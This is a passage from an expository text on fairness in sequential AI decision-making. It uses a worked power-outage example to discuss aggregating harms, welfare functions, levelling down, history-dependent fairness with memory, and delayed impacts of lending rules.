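| Sum of squares | 100 | 68 | 50 |

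Suppose the operator minimizes its own costs plus $\lambda$ times one of these numbers. If the penalty is the sum, the cheapest policy is best for every $\lambda$. If the penalty is the largest loss, the best policy jumps from (10, 0) to (5, 5) when $\lambda$ passes 1. If the penalty is the sum of squares, the best policy changes gradually, with the first cut moving to Hilltop when $\lambda$ passes $1/18$ and the even split becoming best when $\lambda$ passes $1/2$.

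All three penalties use the same baseline and the same losses, and all treat outages as a side effect of saving money. They differ only in how they add up the losses, so the judgement about fairness lies in that choice.

Squaring can also represent harm that grows with each outage. If a neighbourhood's first outage does 1 unit of harm, the second 3, the third 5 and so on, then ten outages do 100 units and five do 25. A plain sum of these harms gives the same totals, 100 if one neighbourhood has all ten outages and 50 if two neighbourhoods have five each. Someone could therefore favour the even split because repeated outages become harder to bear, as with the batteries, or because they think concentrated harm is unfair even when each outage is equally bad. Evidence about the residents could settle whether repeated outages become harder to bear, but not whether concentrated harm is unfair.

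Giving Riverside's losses more weight doesn't produce an even split. Suppose the operator adds $c_R$ to its costs for each cut to Riverside and $c_H$ for each cut to Hilltop. A cut then costs $1 + c_R$ in Riverside and $2 + c_H$ in Hilltop, and the operator makes all ten cuts wherever the cost is lower. Increasing $c_R$ has no effect until it exceeds $c_H + 1$, when all ten outages move to Hilltop. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary delivery company with this problem. Its engineers raise the reward for deliveries to the neglected places, and the system starts neglecting other places.

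When the operator chooses at random, the order of squaring and averaging matters. The operator could toss one coin in June and give the loser all ten outages. Each neighbourhood would expect five, but one of them would certainly get ten. Squaring the expected losses and adding them gives 50, while the expected sum of squares is 100. Fan and colleagues prefer to calculate welfare for each possible outcome and then average, because under the alternative a policy can count as fair even if its outcome is unfair every time. On their approach the single coin toss is as bad as always choosing Riverside, though residents might still value having had an equal chance.

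Beckers and colleagues discuss another way to account for chance: replacing each probability of harm $p$ with a weight $w(p)$ that reflects how people perceive risk. Suppose either one person is certain to suffer 1 unit of harm, or a lottery gives each of two people an even chance of suffering it. The expected total is 1 in both cases. If $w(1) = 1$ and $w(0.5) = 0.42$, the weighted total for the lottery is 0.84, so the lottery looks better. But people often overweight small probabilities. If $w(0.001) = 0.01$, a lottery among 1,000 people has a weighted total of 10 and looks ten times worse than certain harm to one person. The weighting therefore seems to be a better description of people's fears than of fairness.

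### Utilitarian, worst-off and Nash welfare

Economists usually write these rules in terms of how well people are doing instead of what they have lost. A welfare function turns everyone's values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into one number. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family of functions that includes the main ones:

$$W_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

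With $p = 1$ this is the average, or utilitarian welfare. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, called Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the value of the worst-off person. For two neighbourhoods, Nash welfare is $\sqrt{v_1 v_2}$. If a neighbourhood's value is the number of heat waves in which it keeps its power, the three policies score as follows:

| Policy | Values (Riverside, Hilltop) | Utilitarian | Nash | Worst-off |
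|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Past practice | (2, 8) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Even split | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Utilitarian welfare can prefer an unequal result to an equal one if its total is higher. Fan and colleagues note that it ranks values of 10 and 0 above 4 and 4. They discuss a stronger requirement, the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one should increase the score if it narrows the gap between them. Every member of the family with $p$ below 1 satisfies this principle.

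A nonlinear rule can make the best policy harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with the highest expected Nash welfare is hard even to approximate closely, although maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards is tractable.

### Levelling down

One clear advantage of a penalty on harm over a requirement of equality is that it can discourage making one neighbourhood worse off without helping the other. Suppose the operator cuts both neighbourhoods in every heat wave, so the losses are (10, 10). The gap is zero and the policy satisfies demographic parity. But the sum of losses is 20, compared with 10 for either (10, 0) or (5, 5), and the sum of squares is 200, compared with 100 and 50. The largest loss is 10 under both (10, 0) and (10, 10), so a penalty on the largest loss needs a tie-break, such as comparing the next largest loss. Even without one, the operator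 would avoid the extra cuts because of its own costs.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In the outage example, parity alone wouldn't cause levelling down, because an even split costs 15 units and cutting power to everyone costs 30. But if sharing the outages required a new switch costing 20 units, the even split would cost 35. An operator that only had to satisfy parity and minimise cost would then black out both neighbourhoods.

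In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that something similar happens in practice. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. A gap may remain even after they have done as much of this as they reasonably can. They could close it by missing more cancers among white patients, but that would help nobody.

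Equality measures encourage this because they don't specify what level the groups should share. An optimiser that also targets accuracy changes the least certain decisions in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly more flexible models, all three of its group fairness measures had this effect.

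In another medical example, equality can hurt the group it is supposed to help. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, describe a cancer drug with serious side effects for some patients. They assign a value of 0 to a patient who takes the drug without side effects, $-0.4$ to one who goes untreated for a year and $-0.8$ to one who suffers the side effects. If a patient has probability $q$ of avoiding them, the expected value of treatment is

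$$-0.8\,(1-q)$$

Treatment has a higher expected value than the $-0.4$ of no treatment only if $q$ is above 0.5. The hospital already treats everyone above that threshold, and fewer minority patients are above it. Equalising treatment rates might therefore make both groups worse off. The hospital might treat a minority patient with $q = 0.4$, whose expected value falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.48$, and refuse a majority patient with $q = 0.6$, whose expected value falls from $-0.32$ to $-0.4$. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

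Parity fails here partly because it counts treatments instead of their effects on people. A considerate agent with accurate value functions would avoid that mistake. Baumann and colleagues also offer alternatives to equality. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism adds up everyone's welfare but gives the worst-off group extra weight. Sufficientarianism sets a minimum that every group should reach and allows inequality above it. A limit of seven outages per neighbourhood would be a sufficientarian rule, and the operator could satisfy it at a cost of 13 by choosing (7, 3).

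Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum rates of this kind, which they call levelling up, and conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. Shared hardship could do some good, since people in Hilltop might campaign for a better grid if they lost power as often as people in Riverside, but relying on that would risk other people's health.

### Putting people on one scale

These calculations all assume that one outage in Riverside is as bad as one in Hilltop. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may receive rewards on very different scales. A designer could try to correct for this with the caring coefficients, but the researchers say the right values may be hard to find.

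Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person. Watching someone's behaviour therefore can't reveal the scale of their rewards, but that scale can change which policy has the highest total across people. Suppose an outage does 2 units of harm in either neighbourhood, and the operator's costs add 1 in Riverside and 2 in Hilltop. The totals are 3 and 4, so all ten outages go to Riverside. If we double the harm in Riverside, its total rises to 5, and all ten go to Hilltop.

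Defenders of adding often appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, if each person and the AI rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted combination of everyone's. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which Riverside and Hilltop would argue about. The paper also criticises combining preferences at all, on practical, political and foundational grounds.

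Nash welfare partly avoids the problem. Doubling one person's values multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the scores still depend on what counts as zero. Measured in heat waves with power, the even split scores 5 and the cheapest policy 0. If we instead count days with power over all 100 days of summer, the values are (95, 95) and (90, 100), and the scores are 95 and about 94.9. Who gets the outages now makes almost no difference to the score, so even a small saving could justify giving them all to Riverside. Zhong and colleagues note a similar effect in their model, where adding a different constant to everyone's rewards can change the best policy.

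*Policy Aggregation* proposes using rankings, which don't depend on scale. We can treat the summer as one repeated decision in which a share $x$ of the cuts goes to Riverside. If each neighbourhood only wants fewer cuts for itself, Riverside prefers a given policy to a share $1-x$ of all possible policies, and Hilltop prefers it to a share $x$. The Borda count, a voting rule, adds these shares and always gets 1, so every split ties, just as when we added outages.

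Another rule, the proportional veto core, lets any fraction of the voters reject the same fraction of the policies. Riverside and Hilltop each reject the half that is worst for them, which leaves only the even split. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia's experiments favour a third approach, quantile fairness, which looks for a policy that every voter prefers to at least a certain share of the alternatives, and makes that share as large as possible. It also chooses the even split. Using rankings therefore removes the problem of scale, but someone still has to choose between the rules.

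No voting rule has every property we might want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that a method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions only by letting one person decide. Rankings also don't show how much each person has at stake. A household that needs power for a ventilator can rank the policies the same way as one that would only miss a television programme. For outages, a rough comparison of harms is probably better than none.

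### The extension to pluralistic alignment

The Toronto group returned to these questions in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems fit the diversity of human values instead of a single user's values. The group argues that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the collective and protects people's ability to pursue their own goals, but that it doesn't have to conform to other people's preferences or to social norms.

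The paper reuses the rewards and the garden example from *Be Considerate*, but applies the caring coefficients to subgroups as well as individuals. It suggests rewarding the agent according to how well the worst-off subgroup does, or using a voting method within each subgroup to determine its members' collective preferences. It also mentions the generalized Gini welfare function, which gives larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns.

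The Gini rule would fix the problem with unequal coefficients in the outage example. Suppose the neighbourhood with more outages has a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 1. The penalty is then 20 for (10, 0) and 15 for (5, 5), and the even split is best whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The outages don't all move to Hilltop, because Hilltop gets the larger weight as soon as it has more outages than Riverside. The 2024 paper doesn't test this rule, and it presents its work as some possible first steps.

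### People the model leaves out

Each of these rules requires a list of the people in the collective. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given. In *Be Considerate*, the agent doesn't need to know exactly who is present, but an interest that appears in none of its value functions has no effect on its reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate set of value functions could lead the agent to ignore others or harm them. In the 2021 version, they suggest learning the functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't attempt it.

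Even when a developer consults everyone, pooling their answers can hide who loses. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values three options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, each option wins half its comparisons, so all three look equally good. The model might then choose A, leaving half the population with nothing. If the developer keeps the two groups' answers separate, maximizing either Nash welfare or the welfare of the worst-off group selects B, the compromise.

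A policy that looks fair can also be harmful if the model leaves out someone it affects. Suppose a village outside the city gets its water from a pump on Hilltop's power line, and each cut to Hilltop does the village 3 units of harm. An operator that knows only about the two neighbourhoods and penalises the largest loss, with $\lambda$ above 1, chooses the even split. Riverside and Hilltop then lose 5 each, and the village loses 15. If the operator includes the village and applies the same penalty, it chooses the old pattern of eight cuts to Riverside and two to Hilltop, which looked unfair when the model left out the village. Riverside then loses 8, Hilltop 2 and the village 6.

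## Why fairness depends on history

The rules for adding up losses rank whole summers of outages, so an operator choosing whom to cut off in July can apply them only if it knows who lost power in June. Its model may not contain that information. Past outages largely determine whether the next cut is fair, but they don't affect later costs, so a designer has no reason to include them in the model's state.

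In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness over a sequence of decisions can be non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history of states and actions, not just the current state. The paper comes from the same Toronto group as *Be Considerate*. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that repeatedly fails to list a university with suitable programmes. The repetition makes this unfair, since a single omission may be reasonable when a short list can't include every university.

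### Two vaccine schedules

Alamdari and colleagues imagine sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries, 20,000 a month. The cheaper plan supplies country A first, and the alternative splits every shipment between them.

| End of month | A first: total for A | A first: total for B | Split shipments: total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
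| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Both plans deliver 40,000 doses to each country, so they look equally fair at the end. But if A goes first, people in B spend two months without vaccine, and some of them may fall ill. The group concludes that we often need to assess fairness during a process as well as at the end. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its algorithm used past allocations as an input.

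### Scoring a history

To score a history, Alamdari and colleagues use three functions:

- The stakeholder status function $U$ takes the history $\tau_t$ up to step $t$ and returns one number for each stakeholder, measuring how well things have gone for them so far.
- The aggregation function $W$ turns those numbers into a single score. It can be a welfare function or a measure of equality. An extended version, $W_{\text{ex}}$, does the same for a whole series of status reports.
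- The filter $B$ equals 1 at the moments that count towards the score and 0 at all others.

Different choices of moment give four kinds of fairness:

| Kind | Moments that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | The end | $W(U(\tau_T))$ |
| Periodic | Every $p$ steps | $W_{\text{ex}}(U(\tau_p), U(\tau_{2p}), \dots)$ |
| Anytime | Every step | The same, with $p = 1$ |
| Bounded | Whenever $B(\tau_t) = 1$, such as after each million doses | $W_{\text{ex}}$ of the status at those moments |

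The choice of $U$ matters as much as the timing. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares two ways to share outages among a city's zones. One gives every zone the same number of outages. The other cuts roughly the same amount of power from every zone, so zones with higher demand have fewer outages. A schedule that is equal by one measure is unequal by the other. Taking strict turns cost 29% more than the cheapest schedule (465,640 units against 360,210).

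In the outage example, the three orders below all give Riverside (R) and Hilltop (H) five cuts each. The gap is the difference between their number of cuts so far.

| Order of cuts | Gap at the end | Sum of gaps, checked every second heat wave | Sum of gaps, checked every heat wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRHHHHH | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| RHRHRHRHRH | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| RHHRRHHRRH | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A long-term score can't distinguish these orders, while the periodic and anytime scores favour taking turns. The last two orders tie, although under strict alternation Riverside is always the neighbourhood that has lost more. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a score that picks this up. It takes each stakeholder's distance from the average at every step, adds these up over time so that being behind can cancel out being ahead, and only then squares them:

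$$-\sum_i \Big(\sum_t \big(U(\tau_t)_i - \text{mean}(U(\tau_t))\big)\Big)^2$$

If $U$ is minus the number of cuts, the three orders score $-312.5$, $-12.5$ and $-0.5$. The order in which the neighbourhoods swap who goes first scores best.

No order has an anytime total of zero, because someone is behind after every odd-numbered cut. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) apply the same scheme to people with conflicting values, such as five friends whose AI assistant books their restaurants. They warn that a high anytime score may be difficult or impossible to achieve.

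Fairness over time can't always be guaranteed, even when a difference of one item is allowed. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) try to share out goods so that, at the end of every day, nobody would prefer another person's pile, minus one item, to their own. This is always possible for two people but not in general for more, even if the allocator knows in advance what will arrive. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, Choi and Li (2026) find that when the same goods arrive every day, some freedom to reschedule them makes this standard achievable, but stricter standards still mostly can't be met.

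### A coin toss or a counter

Suppose the operator wants to treat the neighbourhoods alike, but its state contains neither the past cuts nor the number of heat waves so far. Every heat wave then looks the same, so it has to cut Riverside with the same probability $p$ each time. The chance of an exact even split over ten heat waves is

$$252\,p^5(1-p)^5$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The best even-handed policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, and it produces a 5–5 split with probability $252/1024$, or about 25%. With probability $112/1024$, about 11%, one neighbourhood gets at least eight of the ten cuts, which is as lopsided as past practice or worse.

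An operator who counts past cuts can always cut the neighbourhood that has had fewer, and toss a coin when they are level. Each neighbourhood then always ends up with five cuts, and the gap between them never exceeds one. Both policies cost 15 on average, so the improvement only requires keeping count.

An operator that knows only how many heat waves have passed could also reach 5–5 by alternating, but only if everything goes to plan. Suppose a switch jams in the second and fourth heat waves, so that Riverside loses power on Hilltop's turn. A fixed rota would end at 7–3. If an operator with a counter also started with Riverside, it would be at 3–1 after the fourth heat wave, then give Hilltop four of the remaining six cuts and end at 5–5.

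Fan and colleagues construct a case in which the record matters even more. One of $n$ people, chosen at random, first receives 1 point, and the agent must then give 1 point to everyone except one person. An agent with a record leaves out the person who already has a point, so everyone ends up with 1 point and Nash welfare is 1. An agent without a record leaves out that person with probability $1/n$. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends up with 0 points and Nash welfare is 0, so expected Nash welfare is $1/n$.

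### Adding memory to the state

The usual remedy is to add a memory $m$ to the state, along with a rule for updating it:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

For the outages, $m$ is the tally of cuts and $\mu$ adds one to it. The current state then includes everything that $U$ depends on. If the overall score is a sum over time, $W(U)$ works like an ordinary reward, and the operator can use standard planning or reinforcement learning.

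Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when $U$ has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute the current value by reading the history one step at a time. A tally over ten heat waves meets this condition, but a tally with no upper limit does not.

Memory slows learning because the agent must find a good action for every combination of situation and record. The group's algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this problem by using counterfactual experience. Suppose the operator cuts Riverside when the tally is 3–2. The cut would have had the same physical effect at 1–4 or 5–0, so the algorithm calculates the tally and reward that would have followed in those cases and learns from them too. It chooses the alternative tallies before it observes the outcome. Otherwise, it might generate more cases after lucky outcomes and overestimate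 how common they are. The group proves that the version that stores a separate value for each state and action converges to an optimal policy under standard conditions.

The main experiment with FairQCM simulates a doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The agent's reward is zero if it wastes the doughnut, and otherwise the logarithm of Nash welfare, calculated with 1 added to each customer's doughnut count. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including one that stored the same counts but did not learn from imagined experience. A recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past, stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

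In the second experiment, a bank lends to four people over 40 steps. The two in group A start with a 0.5 chance of repaying, and the two in group B start with a 0.9 chance. The fairness score is the negative of the difference between the two groups' total loans so far. FairQCM again scored best, and all the methods reached the required 10% profit. The score doesn't measure what happens to the borrowers, although a default lowers their credit rating.

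These results support the claim that imagined experience speeds up learning, but the simulations are small. In the doughnut experiment, FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the method that stored the same counts, so some of its advantage may come from the larger batches.

### What an impact penalty would need

Most impact penalties compare states, so two histories that lead to the same state get the same penalty. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) observe in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* that earlier work on reachability, attainable utility and future tasks treats side effects as Markovian. For such a penalty to respond to ten cuts in one place, the state must record who has already borne which cuts.

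A record alone isn't enough, because relative reachability counts possible futures and so doesn't distinguish a tally of 10–0 from 5–5. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) similarly reports that self-interested agents learning independently in a repeated game failed to take turns even when their state included a memory of the episode. The operator also needs an incentive to keep the tally even, such as a penalty of $\lambda$ times the final gap. This is equivalent to the earlier penalty with equal shares as the baseline, so the designer must again decide what is fair.

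Low and colleagues propose a method that works without changing the agent's state representation. People label complete histories as having, for example, no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and a recurrent network learns to predict the label. The agent then maximises its reward subject to a limit on the probability of each kind of side effect. The method doesn't require anyone to define the harm in advance, and it handled history-dependent side effects in several simulated domains. But training the network requires examples of bad histories, which in the experiments came from training an agent that ignored side effects. A power company would have to simulate summers with unequal outcomes for residents or wait for such summers to happen.

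### The cost of a long record

The number of possible tallies grows quickly with the number of neighbourhoods. Over the course of ten heat waves, with one cut per heat wave, two neighbourhoods can have 66 different pairs of tallies, while 20 neighbourhoods can have about 30 million combinations.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove that a complete record of everyone's totals needs a number of states that grows without limit as time passes, and exponentially with the number of people. They propose fading the past instead. If $u_i^t$ is what person $i$ receives at step $t$, the record is

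$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t$$

where $\gamma_p$ is below 1. The record can then never exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most anyone can receive in one step. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, an event loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and with 0.99 in about 69.

They tested this on an agent that shared two resources per step among ten people, two of whom always gained a lot from them. The complete record worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no better than no memory, while agents with a fading record still kept inequality low. The experiment did not include a record of differences between people, which stays small as long as the agent is fair. The outage operator needs only this kind of record, because its counter policy depends on which neighbourhood is ahead.

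### How far back to go

One reason to limit the record is to reduce computation, but people also disagree about how much of the past should count. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) requires each decision to be fair relative to all earlier ones, though not later ones. Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window of recent decisions, mainly because comparing every pair of individuals over a full history takes too much computation. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie describes a view on which we should minimise inequality at each time, without compensating for past inequality.

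Suppose the operator has made cuts at the old rate of 8–2 for ten summers, so Riverside has had 60 more than Hilltop. If the operator now tries to even up whatever record it keeps, the result depends on the record:

| Past that counts | This summer's cuts (Riverside, Hilltop) | Cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 15 | Even splits |
| Last summer only | (2, 8) | 18 | Swings between (8, 2) and (2, 8) |
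| All, with weight halving each summer | (2, 8) | 18 | Even splits |
| All, at full weight | (0, 10) | 20 | Five more summers of (0, 10), then even splits |

A complete record would leave Hilltop with every outage for six years. Kumar and Yeoh raise a similar worry. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With perfect recall, Bob might get nearly everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. A family that moved to Hilltop last year would likewise lose power to make up for outages it never avoided.

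Fading the past has the opposite fault, because it can make an old injustice disappear from the record without anyone repairing it. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) describes two lecturers, one of whom has taught five more courses than the other over four semesters. If the department splits the work equally from now on, the gap stays at five, but with a discount factor of 0.5, the paper's fairness score reaches 0.99 out of 1 after five semesters. In the outage example, halving the weight each summer evens out the record after a single summer of (2, 8), even though Riverside has still had 54 more cuts than Hilltop.

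Giving past outages less weight over time seems reasonable if they did no lasting harm, since residents move and forget. It is harder to defend if the outages led to illness or closed businesses, because those losses don't shrink as quickly as the weight does.

Later treatment can't make up for every loss. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, discusses a feudal society in which two castes swap places every twenty years. Everyone spends the same share of life as master and as slave, yet the arrangement is objectionable throughout. Cass argues that people should have some things, such as basic liberties and the conditions for living autonomously, at every stage of life, and that having more of them later doesn't compensate for having none now. With most outages, a household that loses power in June can reasonably accept being spared in July as compensation. But a household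 that depends on a ventilator can't, so it needs protection in every heat wave, regardless of how outages have been shared so far.

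## How decisions change the groups they are made about

In its basic form, the outage example has no lasting effect on anyone, but loans do. Repaying a loan makes a borrower a better prospect for the next lender and defaulting makes them a worse one, so today's decisions change the applicants a lender will face later. Research on long-term fairness models these changes. They fit the definition of a side effect, since a bank that maximises its profit on each loan neither aims to change its applicants' credit scores nor counts the change. But they are delayed, and they may affect one group much more than another.

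### A one-step model of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness rules actually help the groups they are meant to protect. In their model, a share $\pi_j(x)$ of group $j$ has credit score $x$, and the lender approves a share $\tau_j(x)$ of those people. Someone with score $x$ repays with probability $p(x)$, whichever group they belong to. Repaying changes a borrower's score by $c_+ > 0$ and defaulting changes it by $c_- < 0$, so a loan changes the score on average by

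$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,p(x) + c_-\,(1 - p(x))$$

The change in the group's mean score is then

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Refused applicants keep their scores, so they add nothing to the sum. The group improves if $\Delta\mu_j$ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call decline "active harm". They also define "relative harm" as the group doing worse than it would under a lender that only maximised profit.

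In a small example, the lender from the earlier lending problem earns 10 units when a borrower repays and loses 30 when one defaults. Repaying adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score, and defaulting subtracts 150. Group A has 100 applicants in five score bands, and the lender approves applicants starting with the highest scores.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Profit per loan | Score change per loan | Group A's mean change if the lender approves this band and all those above |
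|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | +52.5 | +5.25 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 | +30 | +11.25 |
| 70% | 20 | −2 | +7.5 | +12.75 |
| 60% | 20 | −6 | −15 | +9.75 |
| 50% | 30 | −10 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

The last column shows what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. As the lender approves more people, the curve rises while the added borrowers gain from their loans on average, and falls once they lose. Approving 50 people would raise the group's mean score the most, approving 96 would leave it unchanged, and approving all 100 would lower it.

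A lender that maximises profit lends to only 30 people, because it needs a 75% chance of repayment to break even. A borrower's score rises on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Loans to people in the 70% band would therefore help them on average but cost the lender money.

Now add group B, where 60% of applicants are in the top band and 40% are in the next. With no fairness rule, the lender approves everyone in group B, whose mean score rises by 43.5. The gap between the groups grows by 32.25 points. Demographic parity would force the lender to approve the same share of both groups, and the most profitable share depends on how many people are in group B:

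| Rule | Applicants in group B | Share approved | Group A's mean change | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | A 30%, B 100% | +11.25 | 32.25 |
| Parity | 50 | 50% | +12.75 | 13.5 |
| Parity | 400 | 70% | +9.75 | 24.75 |
| Parity | 600 | 100% | −1.5 | 45 |

Parity helps group A when group B is small. When group B is large, the lender would lose so much money by refusing any of group B's good customers that it would rather make bad loans to group A. Group A's applicants are the same in every row, but depending on group B's size, parity can help them, do them relative harm or lower their scores outright.

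With 600 people in group B, equality of opportunity would do better. The lender would approve 70% of group A, whose mean score would rise by 9.75. Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates cause decline in a class of cases where equality of opportunity doesn't. In general, though, either rule can produce improvement, stagnation or decline.

They also prove that maximising profit never causes decline under a mild assumption, which holds in this example. The assumption is roughly that the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to make a profit than the borrower needs for their score to rise on average. It would fail if the lender earned 25 units on a repaid loan instead of 10. The lender would then make an average profit of 3 on each borrower in the 60% band, while that borrower's score would fall by 15 on average. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and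 Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call such people "extractive candidates" and adopt the same assumption to rule them out. The assumption seems least safe for expensive loans to people with few alternatives.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on American credit scores from 2003. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) later used the same data, which count a person as a good risk if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over 18 months. White people make up 88% of the sample and Black people 12%, so the groups are about as unequal in size as those in the last row of the table. Liu and colleagues took the scores and repayment rates from the data but assumed how a loan would affect a borrower's score. They tried several assumptions about these score changes and about profits, and the effects of the fairness rules matched their theory.

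Two further results are relevant to impact penalties. Replacing the strict fairness rule with a penalty in the lender's objective gave qualitatively the same findings, so a softer rule doesn't remove the problem. If the lender underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, the fairness rules cause decline in fewer cases, presumably because some of the extra loans go to people the lender should have approved anyway.

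### Groups that leave

Borrowers in this model keep applying for loans whatever happens to them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when people can stop using a system. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with some accents will lose some of the users who have those accents. Its developer then retrains it on data from the remaining users, and it gets even worse for people with those accents.

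If group $k$ has $n_k$ users and an average loss of $R_k$, its expected size in the next round is

$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as losses rise, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Equal treatment at the start may not last. In one of their examples, the service has to give everyone the same number $\theta$. One group wants $-1$ and the other wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from what they want. When the groups are the same size, $\theta = 0$ minimizes the average loss, and everyone is equally dissatisfied. Suppose that each round a share $e^{-R_k}$ of group $k$ stays, where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, and 1,000 people join each group. If the groups happen to have 1,600 and 1,500 members, $\theta$ shifts slightly towards what the larger one wants, and a round later they have about 1,627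 and 1,517, so the gap has grown from 100 to 110. It keeps growing until the service suits the larger group almost perfectly and retains only about 2% of the smaller group's members each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of instability. Roughly, it occurs when improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to the harm. Their simulated classification task began with two equal groups and similar accuracy for both, but after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained.

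One remedy is to train the model for the worst case among all populations that differ from the observed one by no more than a set amount. This gives extra weight to people with high losses without requiring the developer to know their groups, though it requires a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. On a text autocomplete task with paid online workers, this method raised minority users' satisfaction.

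Recommendation systems can have the same problem. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain that users whose tastes a system predicts badly get less relevant suggestions and engage less with them. They warn that a one-time correction may not last, because the feedback that caused the disparity continues.

### Fairness rules with side effects of their own

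Liu and colleagues followed a single round of decisions. In 2020, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated many rounds, and Google released the software as ML-fairness-gym. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists its four environments: a bank making loans, an agency choosing which sites to monitor for incidents, colleges selecting among applicants who can pay to improve their scores, and a programme allocating vaccines during an epidemic.

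*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the lending results as showing that analysis of a single step failed to predict later outcomes, even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. An agent that satisfied equality of opportunity at each step harmed the disadvantaged group's outcomes in the long run, whereas one that only maximised profit did not.

Ignoring fairness can therefore widen a gap, as it did for the speech recogniser and for the lender with no rule. But a fairness rule applied at every step can also have harmful side effects, because it is another incomplete objective. As in the cancer-drug example, demographic parity counts decisions and not their effects, so a lender that satisfies it as cheaply as possible may do so with loans that harm the borrowers.

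### When applicants respond to approvals

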